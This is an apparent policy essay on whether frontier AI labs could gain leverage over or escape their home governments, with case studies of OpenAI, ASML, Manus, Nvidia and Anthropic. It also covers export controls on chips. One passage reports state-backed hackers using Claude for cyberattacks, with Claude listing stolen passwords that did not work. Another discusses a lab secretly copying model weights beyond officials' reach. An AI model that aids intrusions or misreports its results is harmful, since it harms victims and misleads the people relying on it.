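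The threat of foreign sabotage would probably make a firm more dependent on its home government. A lab can hire security guards and software engineers, but it cannot shoot down missiles, threaten retaliation against China or expel spies. The closer it came to a decisive lead, the more it would need its government's protection, and the government could ask for control over its models in return. A firm could avoid this only if its AI could defend its data centres without the government's help.

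### Whether a lead can grow faster than rivals copy it

All four arguments depend on a lead becoming so large that rivals can't catch up. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead will grow that large, because China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that six months would matter much more if AI systems did the research themselves. They cite Sam Altman's remark that AI might one day do a decade's research in a year, or even in a month.

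Suppose a leading lab automates its research today and a rival does the same six months later. The table shows how many months or years of ordinary progress the leader would make in those six months, and how the result changes if the rival steals the leader's model after one month.

| Speed of automated research | Rival gets there alone after six months | Rival steals the model after one month |
|---|---|---|
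| Same as today | 6 months | 1 month |
| A decade's progress in a year | 5 years | 10 months |
| A decade's progress in a month | 60 years | 10 years |

Within each column, the gap in calendar time stays the same, but the amount of progress that fits into it changes. Being six months behind could therefore do a country little harm today but be disastrous later. A defender of deterrence commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article that stealing the weights also narrows the gap, so a rival that can steal them has less reason to bomb.

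The higher speeds depend on how much chips limit research. AI systems can speed up the thinking and coding in a research project, but they don't give the lab more chips for running experiments. If experiments take up half the time, instant thinking and coding would only double the speed. To make a decade's progress in a year, a lab would have to cut the time spent on experiments to a tenth of the original project time or less, by buying many more chips or choosing its experiments much better. No one knows how much better an AI researcher would be at choosing them. A thief who stole the model would face the same limit, because the thief's chips would limit how much research it could do.

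Selling access to a model also weakens a lab's lead, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. A lab could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose sales, and Anthropic needs the revenue to meet its computing commitments. Researchers can also leave for rivals and take what they know, so a lab's best ideas eventually spread.

A firm's bargaining power with its home government depends on its lead over everyone else the government could call on. Washington can use models from several labs, so a firm such as OpenAI would need a decisive lead over Google, Anthropic and xAI at once. The government can also order a lab to report what it is building or to hand over the model, which a foreign rival would have to steal. A firm could keep its lead over the state only if officials didn't know about it or the firm acted before they could.

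### From a capable model to power over a state

Even a model that knows more than any official controls nothing outside the computers it runs on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They think people can limit AI's power even as its capability grows. To overpower a state, a firm would have to use its model to gain access to things such as weapons, money or communications, and keep that access while the police, the courts and the army tried to cut it off.

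The evidence for this chain is strongest on breaking into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude listed as stolen did not work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

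Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about a dozen large companies, and then to more than 40 other organisations, instead of putting it on general sale, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. For a time, a private company decided who could use one of the world's best tools for breaking into computers. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but it also created the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, because a company can still use a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

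The same episode is weak evidence that a lab could defy a state. The simulated network had no defenders, whereas a government under attack would disconnect systems, change passwords and find the source. The later models are stronger, but breaking into a bank or a power station is different from controlling it for long. Governments with excellent hackers have spent years inside each other's networks without taking over a country. Within three months of Anthropic's announcement, the White House was deciding which companies could use such models, and the labs complied.

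A lab with a decisive lead would also depend on suppliers under its government's authority. Its models run in data centres that use public electricity, often on chips rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Officials could have the power cut and the staff arrested while the model was still running. To withstand this, the lab would need to have secretly set up copies of the model beyond officials' reach, on enough chips to be useful.

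The "superweapons" that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would need factories as well as designs. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom worked on producing the uranium and plutonium. A superhuman scientist might find a cheaper design, but someone would still have to obtain materials, build machines and test them. A private company that did this in the United States would be openly breaking the law. Cyberweapons are an exception because a lab can build and use them with the computers it already has. The objection could also weaken if robotics improves or if a government lets a lab run its arms factories.

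A lab could get people to do the physical work by paying, persuading or deceiving them. Amodei's point about hundreds of millions of users is relevant because a firm that influenced voters or advised ministers might get what it wanted through ordinary politics. This route to power would be slower, and rival firms could use it too. It is also closer to structural power than to conquest, because officials would still make the decisions and could stop listening to the firm.

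Dependence may be the more realistic danger for a government. If its ministries ran payments, intelligence and military supplies on one firm's models, the firm could demand a great deal by threatening to withdraw the models. The government would have very poor alternatives, but it could still offer something the firm wanted, such as protection from foreign attack. It could also improve its position by paying to keep a second supplier ready.

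## Whether a frontier AI firm can leave

A firm gains bargaining power from having another country ready to take it in, much as a government does from having a second supplier ready. Executives have hinted at leaving several times since 2023, but they meant different things by it. A company can stop selling in a country and keep its offices where they are, move its headquarters or its legal seat (the place whose company law governs it), or stay where it is and build its next laboratory or data centre abroad.

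What a home government loses depends on how a frontier AI firm leaves. If the firm stops selling there, local users lose a product and the firm loses their money. If it moves its legal seat, the government loses some tax and some legal control, even if no staff move. If it builds new capacity abroad, there will be fewer future jobs at home, but what the firm has already built stays in the country. To escape its home government altogether, a firm would have to put its seat, staff, chips and model weights beyond that government's reach, and no leading developer has tried.

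### Stopping sales: OpenAI in Europe

On 24 May 2023, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and would stop operating there only if it couldn't (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). His main worry was that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety duties.

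EU politicians rejected the threat by OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, to leave Europe over regulation. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, said the rules "cannot be bargained", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers would not let companies blackmail them. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave. According to The Decoder (2023), few people had believed his threat because leaving would have handed Google a market of more than 500 million people.

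OpenAI got softer rules in the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act, but it had asked for them long before Sam Altman threatened to leave the EU. Documents obtained by TIME show that its staff met European Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a white paper that September, arguing that a general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself. The Parliament's text left out earlier wording that OpenAI had opposed. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is unclear how much OpenAI contributed to the change. Still, lobbying is a better explanation than Altman's threat, which he withdrew after two days.

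At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored it on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for opting out of having personal data used in training. Although Italy is a small part of OpenAI's market, the company chose to comply within a month. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023, while Ireland's regulator was asking about its privacy safeguards. Delaying a product is probably the most common form of market withdrawal, and it gives a company some leverage because voters notice when neighbouring countries have a product that they lack.

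By 2025 OpenAI had promised to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* lists EU states among the company's top markets for subscribers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that Google, xAI and Anthropic also signed. Meta declined to sign but did not leave, accepting the prospect of closer scrutiny and larger fines.

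A frontier AI firm's threat to withdraw from its home market would be much less credible than a threat to leave a foreign market, as the EU is for OpenAI. Anthropic, for example, would give up most of its revenue by leaving the US.

### Moving the headquarters: OpenAI in California

In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Political and legal resistance to the plan was endangering $19 billion of funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI denied the Journal's report. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it was "proud to be a California-based company", and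 notes that it was unclear how seriously anyone had taken the idea of leaving.

A frontier AI firm could plausibly move to another American state. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 without losing its American customers, investors or suppliers. But moving would not have freed OpenAI from oversight by California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets. The state's law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI's nonprofit parent was already a Delaware corporation, so he would still have had a claim over its California assets after a move. A move would also have taken time, and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, could cut its contribution if the restructuring was not finished by the end of the year.

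OpenAI and the California Attorney General settled on 27 October 2025. The Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says that OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, and that the Attorney General will not object to the restructuring. It also says that OpenAI is able to expand in the state "as a result of this agreement", which seems to acknowledge that OpenAI's location was part of the bargain.

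OpenAI's promise to stay is subject to its directors' legal duties and the nonprofit's mission, so a board that decided the mission required a move could probably make one. Before agreeing to a relocation, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice, and he may hire experts to study the plan at OpenAI's expense. The memorandum gives him no express veto, so he would have those three weeks to find grounds to sue.

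It is unclear whether talk of leaving helped OpenAI. The company got the restructuring it wanted and made a promise about its headquarters as part of the deal, so both sides evidently valued its presence in the state. But California's attorney general also won safety commitments much like Delaware's, and he might have accepted the same terms had nobody talked of leaving.

### Building elsewhere: ASML in the Netherlands

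ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the patterns on advanced chips, did much better with a smaller threat. In March 2024, the NL Times article *Dutch gov't scrambling behind the scenes to keep ASML in the Netherlands* relayed a newspaper report that the company had threatened to expand abroad and was looking at France. *Project Beethoven* (Houtzager, 2024) lists ASML's complaints as strict immigration policy and too little public spending on infrastructure, both of which made it hard to bring engineers to Eindhoven and house them there.

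ASML's threat to expand elsewhere was believable because carrying it out would have cost the company little. It could have put its next buildings in another country while keeping its existing factories and customers. The Dutch government had also seen Unilever give up its Dutch headquarters for London in 2020, and Shell do the same in 2022.

On 28 March the cabinet announced a €2.51 billion plan for the region, which officials called Project Beethoven. According to NL Times' *Over €2.5 billion confirmed for Eindhoven area, technical education*, €1.28 billion came from a national growth fund, €450 million from the central government and €780 million from the Eindhoven region. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to invest €2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (2024) describes the plan as spending on education, research and infrastructure, so the money did not go directly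 to ASML. But the ministry also explained the plan in a letter to the company, and the economy minister, Micky Adriaansens, said she expected ASML to stay "including for statutory and tax purposes", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics.

ASML made no commitment when the Dutch government announced the spending. Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML* (2024) reported that the company welcomed the money but was still deciding where to grow. In April, it signed a letter of intent with Eindhoven for a new site with room for up to 20,000 workers.

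Adriaansens herself said of ASML, "I don't know if they would leave," in an interview quoted by TweakTown's *Dutch government kicks off 'Operation Beethoven' to stop ASML from moving*. She added that the company's growth was straining local infrastructure. The region might have received some of this money anyway because of that strain, though hardly so much in one month.

ASML's case fits the theory that firms have leverage until they build, since the company was bargaining over buildings that did not yet exist. But its leverage did not extend to export controls. The Netherlands had already stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, under American pressure, and in January 2024 it revoked a licence covering two older models. Chinese buyers had taken 46 percent of the lithography systems ASML sold in the third quarter of 2023, so this was a serious loss of business, and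 the Beethoven money did not reverse it. Moving to France would not have helped, because ASML's machines contain American parts and so fall under American export law wherever they are assembled.

### Training where the law is kinder: Getty Images in London

A company can also avoid a law by doing just the regulated activity where the law doesn't apply and selling the result where it does, a practice known as jurisdictional arbitrage. The picture agency Getty Images faced this problem when it sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court in 2023. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model.

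English copyright law applies to copying that takes place in the United Kingdom. Stability had trained the model on rented computers in the United States, and during the trial in June 2025 Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any of it took place in Britain. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by offering the finished model to British users. In November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could count as an article under the import rule, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights do not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks, which had appeared in some generated images. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of an infringing copy.

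Stability, a British company with British offices, therefore avoided a British court's ruling on the central complaint without moving its headquarters. There is no sign that it chose American computers to avoid the ruling, and much of the world's cloud capacity is in the United States. It still faced the dispute there, because Getty also sued in the United States.

Moving training abroad to avoid a rule works best when a country regulates training but not sales. Governments with large markets can counter it by attaching the rule to the sale. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and its preamble states that this should apply wherever the model was trained. A developer could avoid that rule only by giving up European customers, an option OpenAI raised in May 2023 and dropped within days.

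### Moving nearly everything: Manus

The developer of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, comes closest to a complete departure. The company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Four months after launching Manus in March 2025, it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By the end of the year it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing by a fifth each month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

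Meta bought Manus in late December for about $2 billion. China's government responded in stages:

- On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said that it and other departments would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).
- In March officials barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports. The *Financial Times* broke that story, and the government has not publicly confirmed it.
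- On 27 April the country's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that its statement was one line long, did not name Meta and gave no reasons.

*The Wall Street Journal* then reported that Beijing wanted the deal reversed within several weeks and the company's Chinese assets restored to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. The reversal took longer than that. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale "to comply with regulatory requirements", according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta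 deal collapses* (2026) reported that by early September the company was independent again under its original founders.

The published order covered the sale of Manus but not its earlier move to Singapore. Manus was apparently free to move, but not to pass what it had developed in China to an American owner. Manus, in Singapore, and Meta, in California, both obeyed, probably because Manus's founders were in China, where officials could keep them, and because Meta earns about a tenth of its revenue from advertisers in China, although its apps are blocked there.

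Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier lab would be. When it launched, it ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it had no large model of its own to protect and no data centres to leave behind. The order came less than a month before Trump was due in Beijing, so it may have been partly a bargaining move. Chinese founders could conclude from it that they should stay and accept the government's terms, or that they should start their companies abroad before there is anything in China to reclaim.

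### Invitations to Anthropic

Anthropic has not publicly threatened to leave the United States, but two European governments have tried to attract it. After the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, British officials, backed by the prime minister's office, drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a stock market listing in both London and New York. National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* reports this, citing the *Financial Times*. Officials called the double listing "the dream" but thought it unlikely, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *UK Courts Anthropic With London Expansion Push and Possible Dual Listing*. None of the reported proposals would have moved the company's headquarters or taken its models out of American jurisdiction.

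On 28 June 2026, two weeks after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its newest models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission proposing the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not say how it could be done and expected people to doubt it was possible, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Anthropic had not replied when Reuters published.

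The consultant Dan Toma objects in a guest column, *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026), that "moving a company does not necessarily move its dependencies". He gives no sources for his figures, but this point doesn't depend on them. If Anthropic moved its head office to Vienna, it would still run on chips designed in the United States, mostly in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Pröll could offer the company a friendlier legislature, but his letter did not say what Europe would do if Washington told those suppliers to stop serving it.

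Such invitations may still help Anthropic a little. Washington has to consider that pressure on the company gives other governments a chance to win its next office or research team, the kind of loss that moved the Dutch cabinet to act.

### What holds an American lab in place

Redwood Research's blog post *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* gives the fullest argument that a whole frontier firm could not leave. It assumes that a company would move to escape the American government's power, so renting from American cloud companies abroad would defeat the purpose. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and weights, and Washington has some control over each.

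| What the lab needs | What Washington can do | What the lab could try |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse to license their export, and press manufacturers not to sell replacements | Rent from foreign owners, who also depend on American technology |
| Model weights | Forbid their export by letter | Train a new model abroad |
| Staff | Prosecute those who take controlled technology with them | Hire abroad, or rely on what people remember |
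| Money | Block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, by declaring an emergency | Use foreign banks, though the large ones need access to American markets |
| Customers | Shut the lab out of federal contracts and perhaps the wider American market | Sell to the rest of the world |
| A foreign legal seat | Go on taxing the lab as an American company | Merge with a large foreign company |

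A secret departure looks impossible. Redwood Research points out that smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier firm would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. If the company left without its weights and soon released a strong model, investigators would suspect that someone had copied the weights.

The law on model weights favours the government more clearly when a lab tries to leave the country than when it serves foreign customers. Those customers normally use a model that stays on American servers, and lawyers disagree about whether giving them access counts as an export. Moving the company would mean taking the weights abroad. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the June order on Anthropic's models explicitly covered "sending or taking" them outside the United States, as well as releasing them to foreigners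 inside the country, a more debatable restriction.

US tax law removes much of the reason for a lab to move only its legal seat. If an American company comes under a new foreign parent and its old shareholders end up with at least 80 percent of that parent, the United States still taxes the parent as American. Groups with a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new country are exempt, but no leading American lab is close to that in any foreign country. A lab worth $900 billion that wanted to bring its shareholders' stake below 80 percent by merging would need a foreign partner worth more than $225 billion.

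Redwood Research's case is weaker where it relies on emergency economic powers to freeze the company's money, because judges have recently been reading those powers narrowly. Redwood responds that the Supreme Court's tariff ruling concerned taxes, whereas the law was written to block transactions. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the law's exemption for information, which a lab would certainly invoke. Redwood also acknowledges that it found no good estimates of where each firm's computing power is located. It gives less attention to a slow departure, in which a lab puts each new team and data centre abroad without ever announcing a move.

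The US government already lets AI companies build a good deal abroad, on conditions. OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 with the administration's support, and the project needs American export licences for its chips. Such projects give a lab more electricity but don't reduce the government's control, since officials can withhold the next shipment of chips.

The odds matter as much as the destination. In the earlier example of Nash's model, the firm got 55 from a deal at home. Suppose that life abroad would be worth 90 to it if everything got out, but only 10 if the government stopped the move halfway. If p is the chance of success, leaving is worth more than staying when

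90p + 10(1 − p) > 55, which means p > 0.56

A generous host could raise the value of a successful move from 90 to 100, and the firm would then need a 50 percent chance of success. If instead success were still worth 90 but the executives risked prison, so that failure was worth −30, the firm would need a 71 percent chance. Given what officials can do to the chips and weights, the real chance of success is probably far below any of these figures. By Muthoo's reasoning, a threat to relocate the whole company should then gain the firm nothing.

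ASML, the one company here that clearly gained from threatening to leave, talked of expanding elsewhere but never proposed to move what it already had. A frontier AI firm could likewise plan to put its next data centre in the Gulf or its next research team in London, and an American government that cares about jobs or prestige might pay something to prevent it. The firm would have much less leverage against a security order. The Dutch example suggests that governments will spend money to keep a company's growth at home but will not relax limits on what it may sell to a rival power.

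A court case or a training run abroad would provide better evidence. If Commerce ordered a lab not to take unreleased weights abroad and the lab sued, judges would have to decide whether weights count as speech. If someone outside the United States trained a model as good as the best American ones, on chips that Washington could not cut off, a departing lab would at least have somewhere to go. China's developers come closest to this, but an American lab could hardly join them.

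It remains uncertain whether a firm's researchers would follow it abroad. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way within days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs in the same country, under the same law and with as many chips as before, so the episode does not show that they would have moved abroad.

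## Who controls the chips, the electricity and the researchers

When Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023, it could promise them as many chips as before because it already had the chips. A frontier AI company depends on others for most of what it works with. It buys or rents its chips, draws power from grids that others run and employs researchers who can resign. Anyone who could withhold one of these inputs can leave the company worse off if it fails to reach a deal with its government.

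### Why so few companies supply the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. A new competitor would need a comparable design, manufacturing capacity at TSMC and a supply of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make in large quantities. It would also need software, because programmers have written AI code for Nvidia's CUDA system since 2007, and a lab that changes supplier has to adapt and retest much of its code. Google and Amazon have designed chips that Anthropic uses, but both had billions of dollars to spend and their own data centres to test the chips in.

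A foreign buyer who drops Nvidia usually ends up with another American company. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are still the best available for training, and a buyer who chose AMD or Qualcomm instead would have to get the same approvals from Washington, according to EnterpriseAM's article on Gulf data centres, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). US rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These chips stay under American control even after a foreign company builds them into its own servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

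An American lab doesn't need an export licence to put chips in a data centre in Ohio, so the Commerce Department's control over chips mostly affects what a lab builds abroad. At home the Pentagon could use a priority order to move ahead of a lab in Nvidia's queue, but Nvidia would largely decide which other customers had to wait. Companies that rent out chips have more direct control, though most of Anthropic's suppliers have committed their capacity to it for years.

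### Washington's hold on a data centre in the Gulf

In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave the United Arab Emirates easier access to advanced American chips than any other country in the Middle East. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the licence requirement for the country but exempts Emirati government agencies, the local companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the eight as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them, so it would have to apply before receiving such chips there on the same terms.

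G42 and Core42 lose their exemption after 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or win a new approval. EnterpriseAM notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming an American company involves, which gives both firms a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who will decide. OpenAI's exemption has no such deadline, but Commerce can change export rules without public notice or a waiting period, so it could remove OpenAI from the list as quickly as it added the company.

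The exemption covers delivery of the chips, and other rules govern what their owner does with them. In November the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot buy. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries on the same restricted list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. G42 had earlier won approval to buy the equivalent of 35,000 newer and more powerful chips, so renting out about 2 percent of them would exceed the limit.

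The rule also covers chips already installed. An owner who starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the limit needs an American licence, even if the original sale was legal. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

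American officials can't switch off a rack of chips in Abu Dhabi, however. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Officials rely instead on the owner needing new chips as the old ones lose their value, and they can blacklist an owner who ignores them. A Gulf state that broke with Washington would still have working chips for some time, but it would lose American military protection. Attackers struck two Amazon sites in the Emirates in March 2026, and Amazon said in September that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its zones there.

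### Nvidia, Washington and Beijing

Nvidia supplies chips rather than competing with OpenAI on frontier models, but every frontier firm's home government has to deal with it, and its case is the best test of whether a government and a chip supplier depend on each other equally. The 15 percent revenue share that Nvidia and AMD accepted in August 2025 covered weaker chips, but in December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed: sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, buyers had to follow compliance checks, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The US government also charged a 25 percent import tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing, which avoids the constitutional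 ban on export taxes, at least on paper.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue. The government would have collected about $600 million if the tariff had applied to the full price of every chip. On 17 November, Nvidia disclosed that it was no longer shipping these chips (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, didn't explain why. The most likely reason is that Beijing had stopped letting the chips in, even though Washington had approved their sale in return for the tariff. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large imports (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

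The loss hardly hurt Nvidia. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the new rule on rented computing could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data centre revenue next year. Kress replied that revenue would not fall because demand was so far ahead of supply. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but while chips are scarce, a ban on one set of buyers mostly changes who gets them. Washington's control over Nvidia's sales would hurt the company much more if demand slumped.

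### The resignation and return of Jensen Huang

On 8 November Nvidia's board opened an investigation after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Some reports alleged that he had an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom American authorities reportedly suspected of spying. Nobody has publicly shown that Huang gave away secrets or broke the law. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November without giving a reason. By then its shares had fallen by as much as 19 percent, a loss of more than $855 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026).

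On 17 November Huang admitted "serious mistakes in my personal life" and offered to come back. Hours later the chairman, Harvey Jones, told analysts that Huang had resigned "after disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct" and that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Hanson (2026) reports both statements in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*.

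The board unanimously reversed itself on 23 November. NVIDIA's press release gives two reasons: the directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and input from "senior levels of the United States government" had left them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump had spent a week arguing for Huang's return. WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (2026) reports that Trump first said he "would certainly not mind" it, then called for it on social media and spoke to Huang the day before the vote. Afterwards Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

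No statute lets a president choose Nvidia's chief executive, but Trump's officials had influence over whether the directors could rehire Jensen Huang. Nvidia was under investigation for its exports and the press had linked Huang to a suspected spy, so the company could hardly take him back without an assurance that there was no danger, which only officials could give. Trump's own reason for wanting Huang back, though, was that the government depended on Nvidia. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) quotes Trump as saying the country needed Huang's leadership for the sake of the American economy. South Korean ministers gave much the same reason for freeing Samsung's Lee Jae-yong.

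Trump probably claims too much credit, since many people already wanted what he asked for. By 18 November about 198,000 people had signed an open letter calling for Huang's return, including more than 10,000 who said they worked at Nvidia, according to Mint's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan*. Investors seem to have wanted it too. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a report that the shares rose more than 30 percent before the market opened on the 23rd, although prices at that hour are based on few trades. Imposing a chief executive against the wishes of staff and shareholders would be much better evidence of a president's control.

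Huang's return also did not end the scrutiny of Nvidia, including from the rest of the government. The board's investigation continues, three House committee chairs have asked Huang for an interview in December, and California's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. Trump himself said that Nvidia should keep investigating its compliance with export controls. The administration had issued its rule on rented computing a week before the reinstatement, and BIS made the unusual admission that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed to protect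 relations with Beijing.

### Electricity and the states

Washington has less control over electricity. In most of the country, state regulators approve power plants and the terms on which utilities serve large customers, and counties control land use. A federal commission oversees transmission between states, but it has little authority over the main Texas grid, which Texas kept largely separate to avoid federal regulation. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres and offered federal land for them, but he can't make a state connect a data centre to the grid.

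In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for new data centres. By the end of 2025, developers had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new users to the state's grid, over twice its record demand, although many of those requests were speculative or duplicated. A pause can delay a lab's growth, but it does not affect sites already running, such as OpenAI's first Stargate data centre at Abilene, and developers can take new projects to another state. Texas would also lose construction work and property tax during a long pause, which limits what it could demand. Several large states acting together would have much more bargaining power.

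Ohio got better terms from data centre developers after a pause on new connections. In March 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped approving new data centre connections around Columbus because its lines were full. When state regulators let it resume in July 2025, they made large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they had asked for, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13, presumably because many developers were never sure they would build. The companies that remained accepted the terms, which suggests they needed the connection more than Ohio needed any one of them.

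A lab can try to supply its own electricity. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it ran gas turbines on site instead of waiting for the grid, under a disputed exemption for temporary equipment. It still needed a county permit to keep 15 of them, which it got in July 2025. Delay matters most to a firm that has already paid for chips. Anthropic reserves computing capacity long before it needs it, so a grid connection that arrives a year late could leave expensive equipment idle or force its supplier to find room elsewhere.

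### Visas and resignations

American labs recruit much of their staff from abroad, although they publish few figures. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers who published leading AI papers in 2022. Among the best of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The count includes university researchers and uses degrees instead of birthplace, so it is only a rough guide to who works at OpenAI or Anthropic.

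The federal government decides which foreign researchers may come to the United States and on what terms. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, for applicants outside the country, to last a year unless he extended it. A lab that pays a researcher millions of dollars can afford this, so the payment burdens universities and start-ups more. Refusing or revoking visas would hurt the labs far more. So would rules that stop foreign staff from doing their work, like the June 2026 order that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models. But a researcher whom Washington sends home may then work for a Chinese lab, so carrying out this threat could also harm the government.

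The government can't use the Defense Production Act to make a researcher stay, and the firm can do little to keep one either, because California law voids most noncompete agreements. Foreign staff are less free to leave than their American colleagues, because an H-1B worker who leaves a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country.

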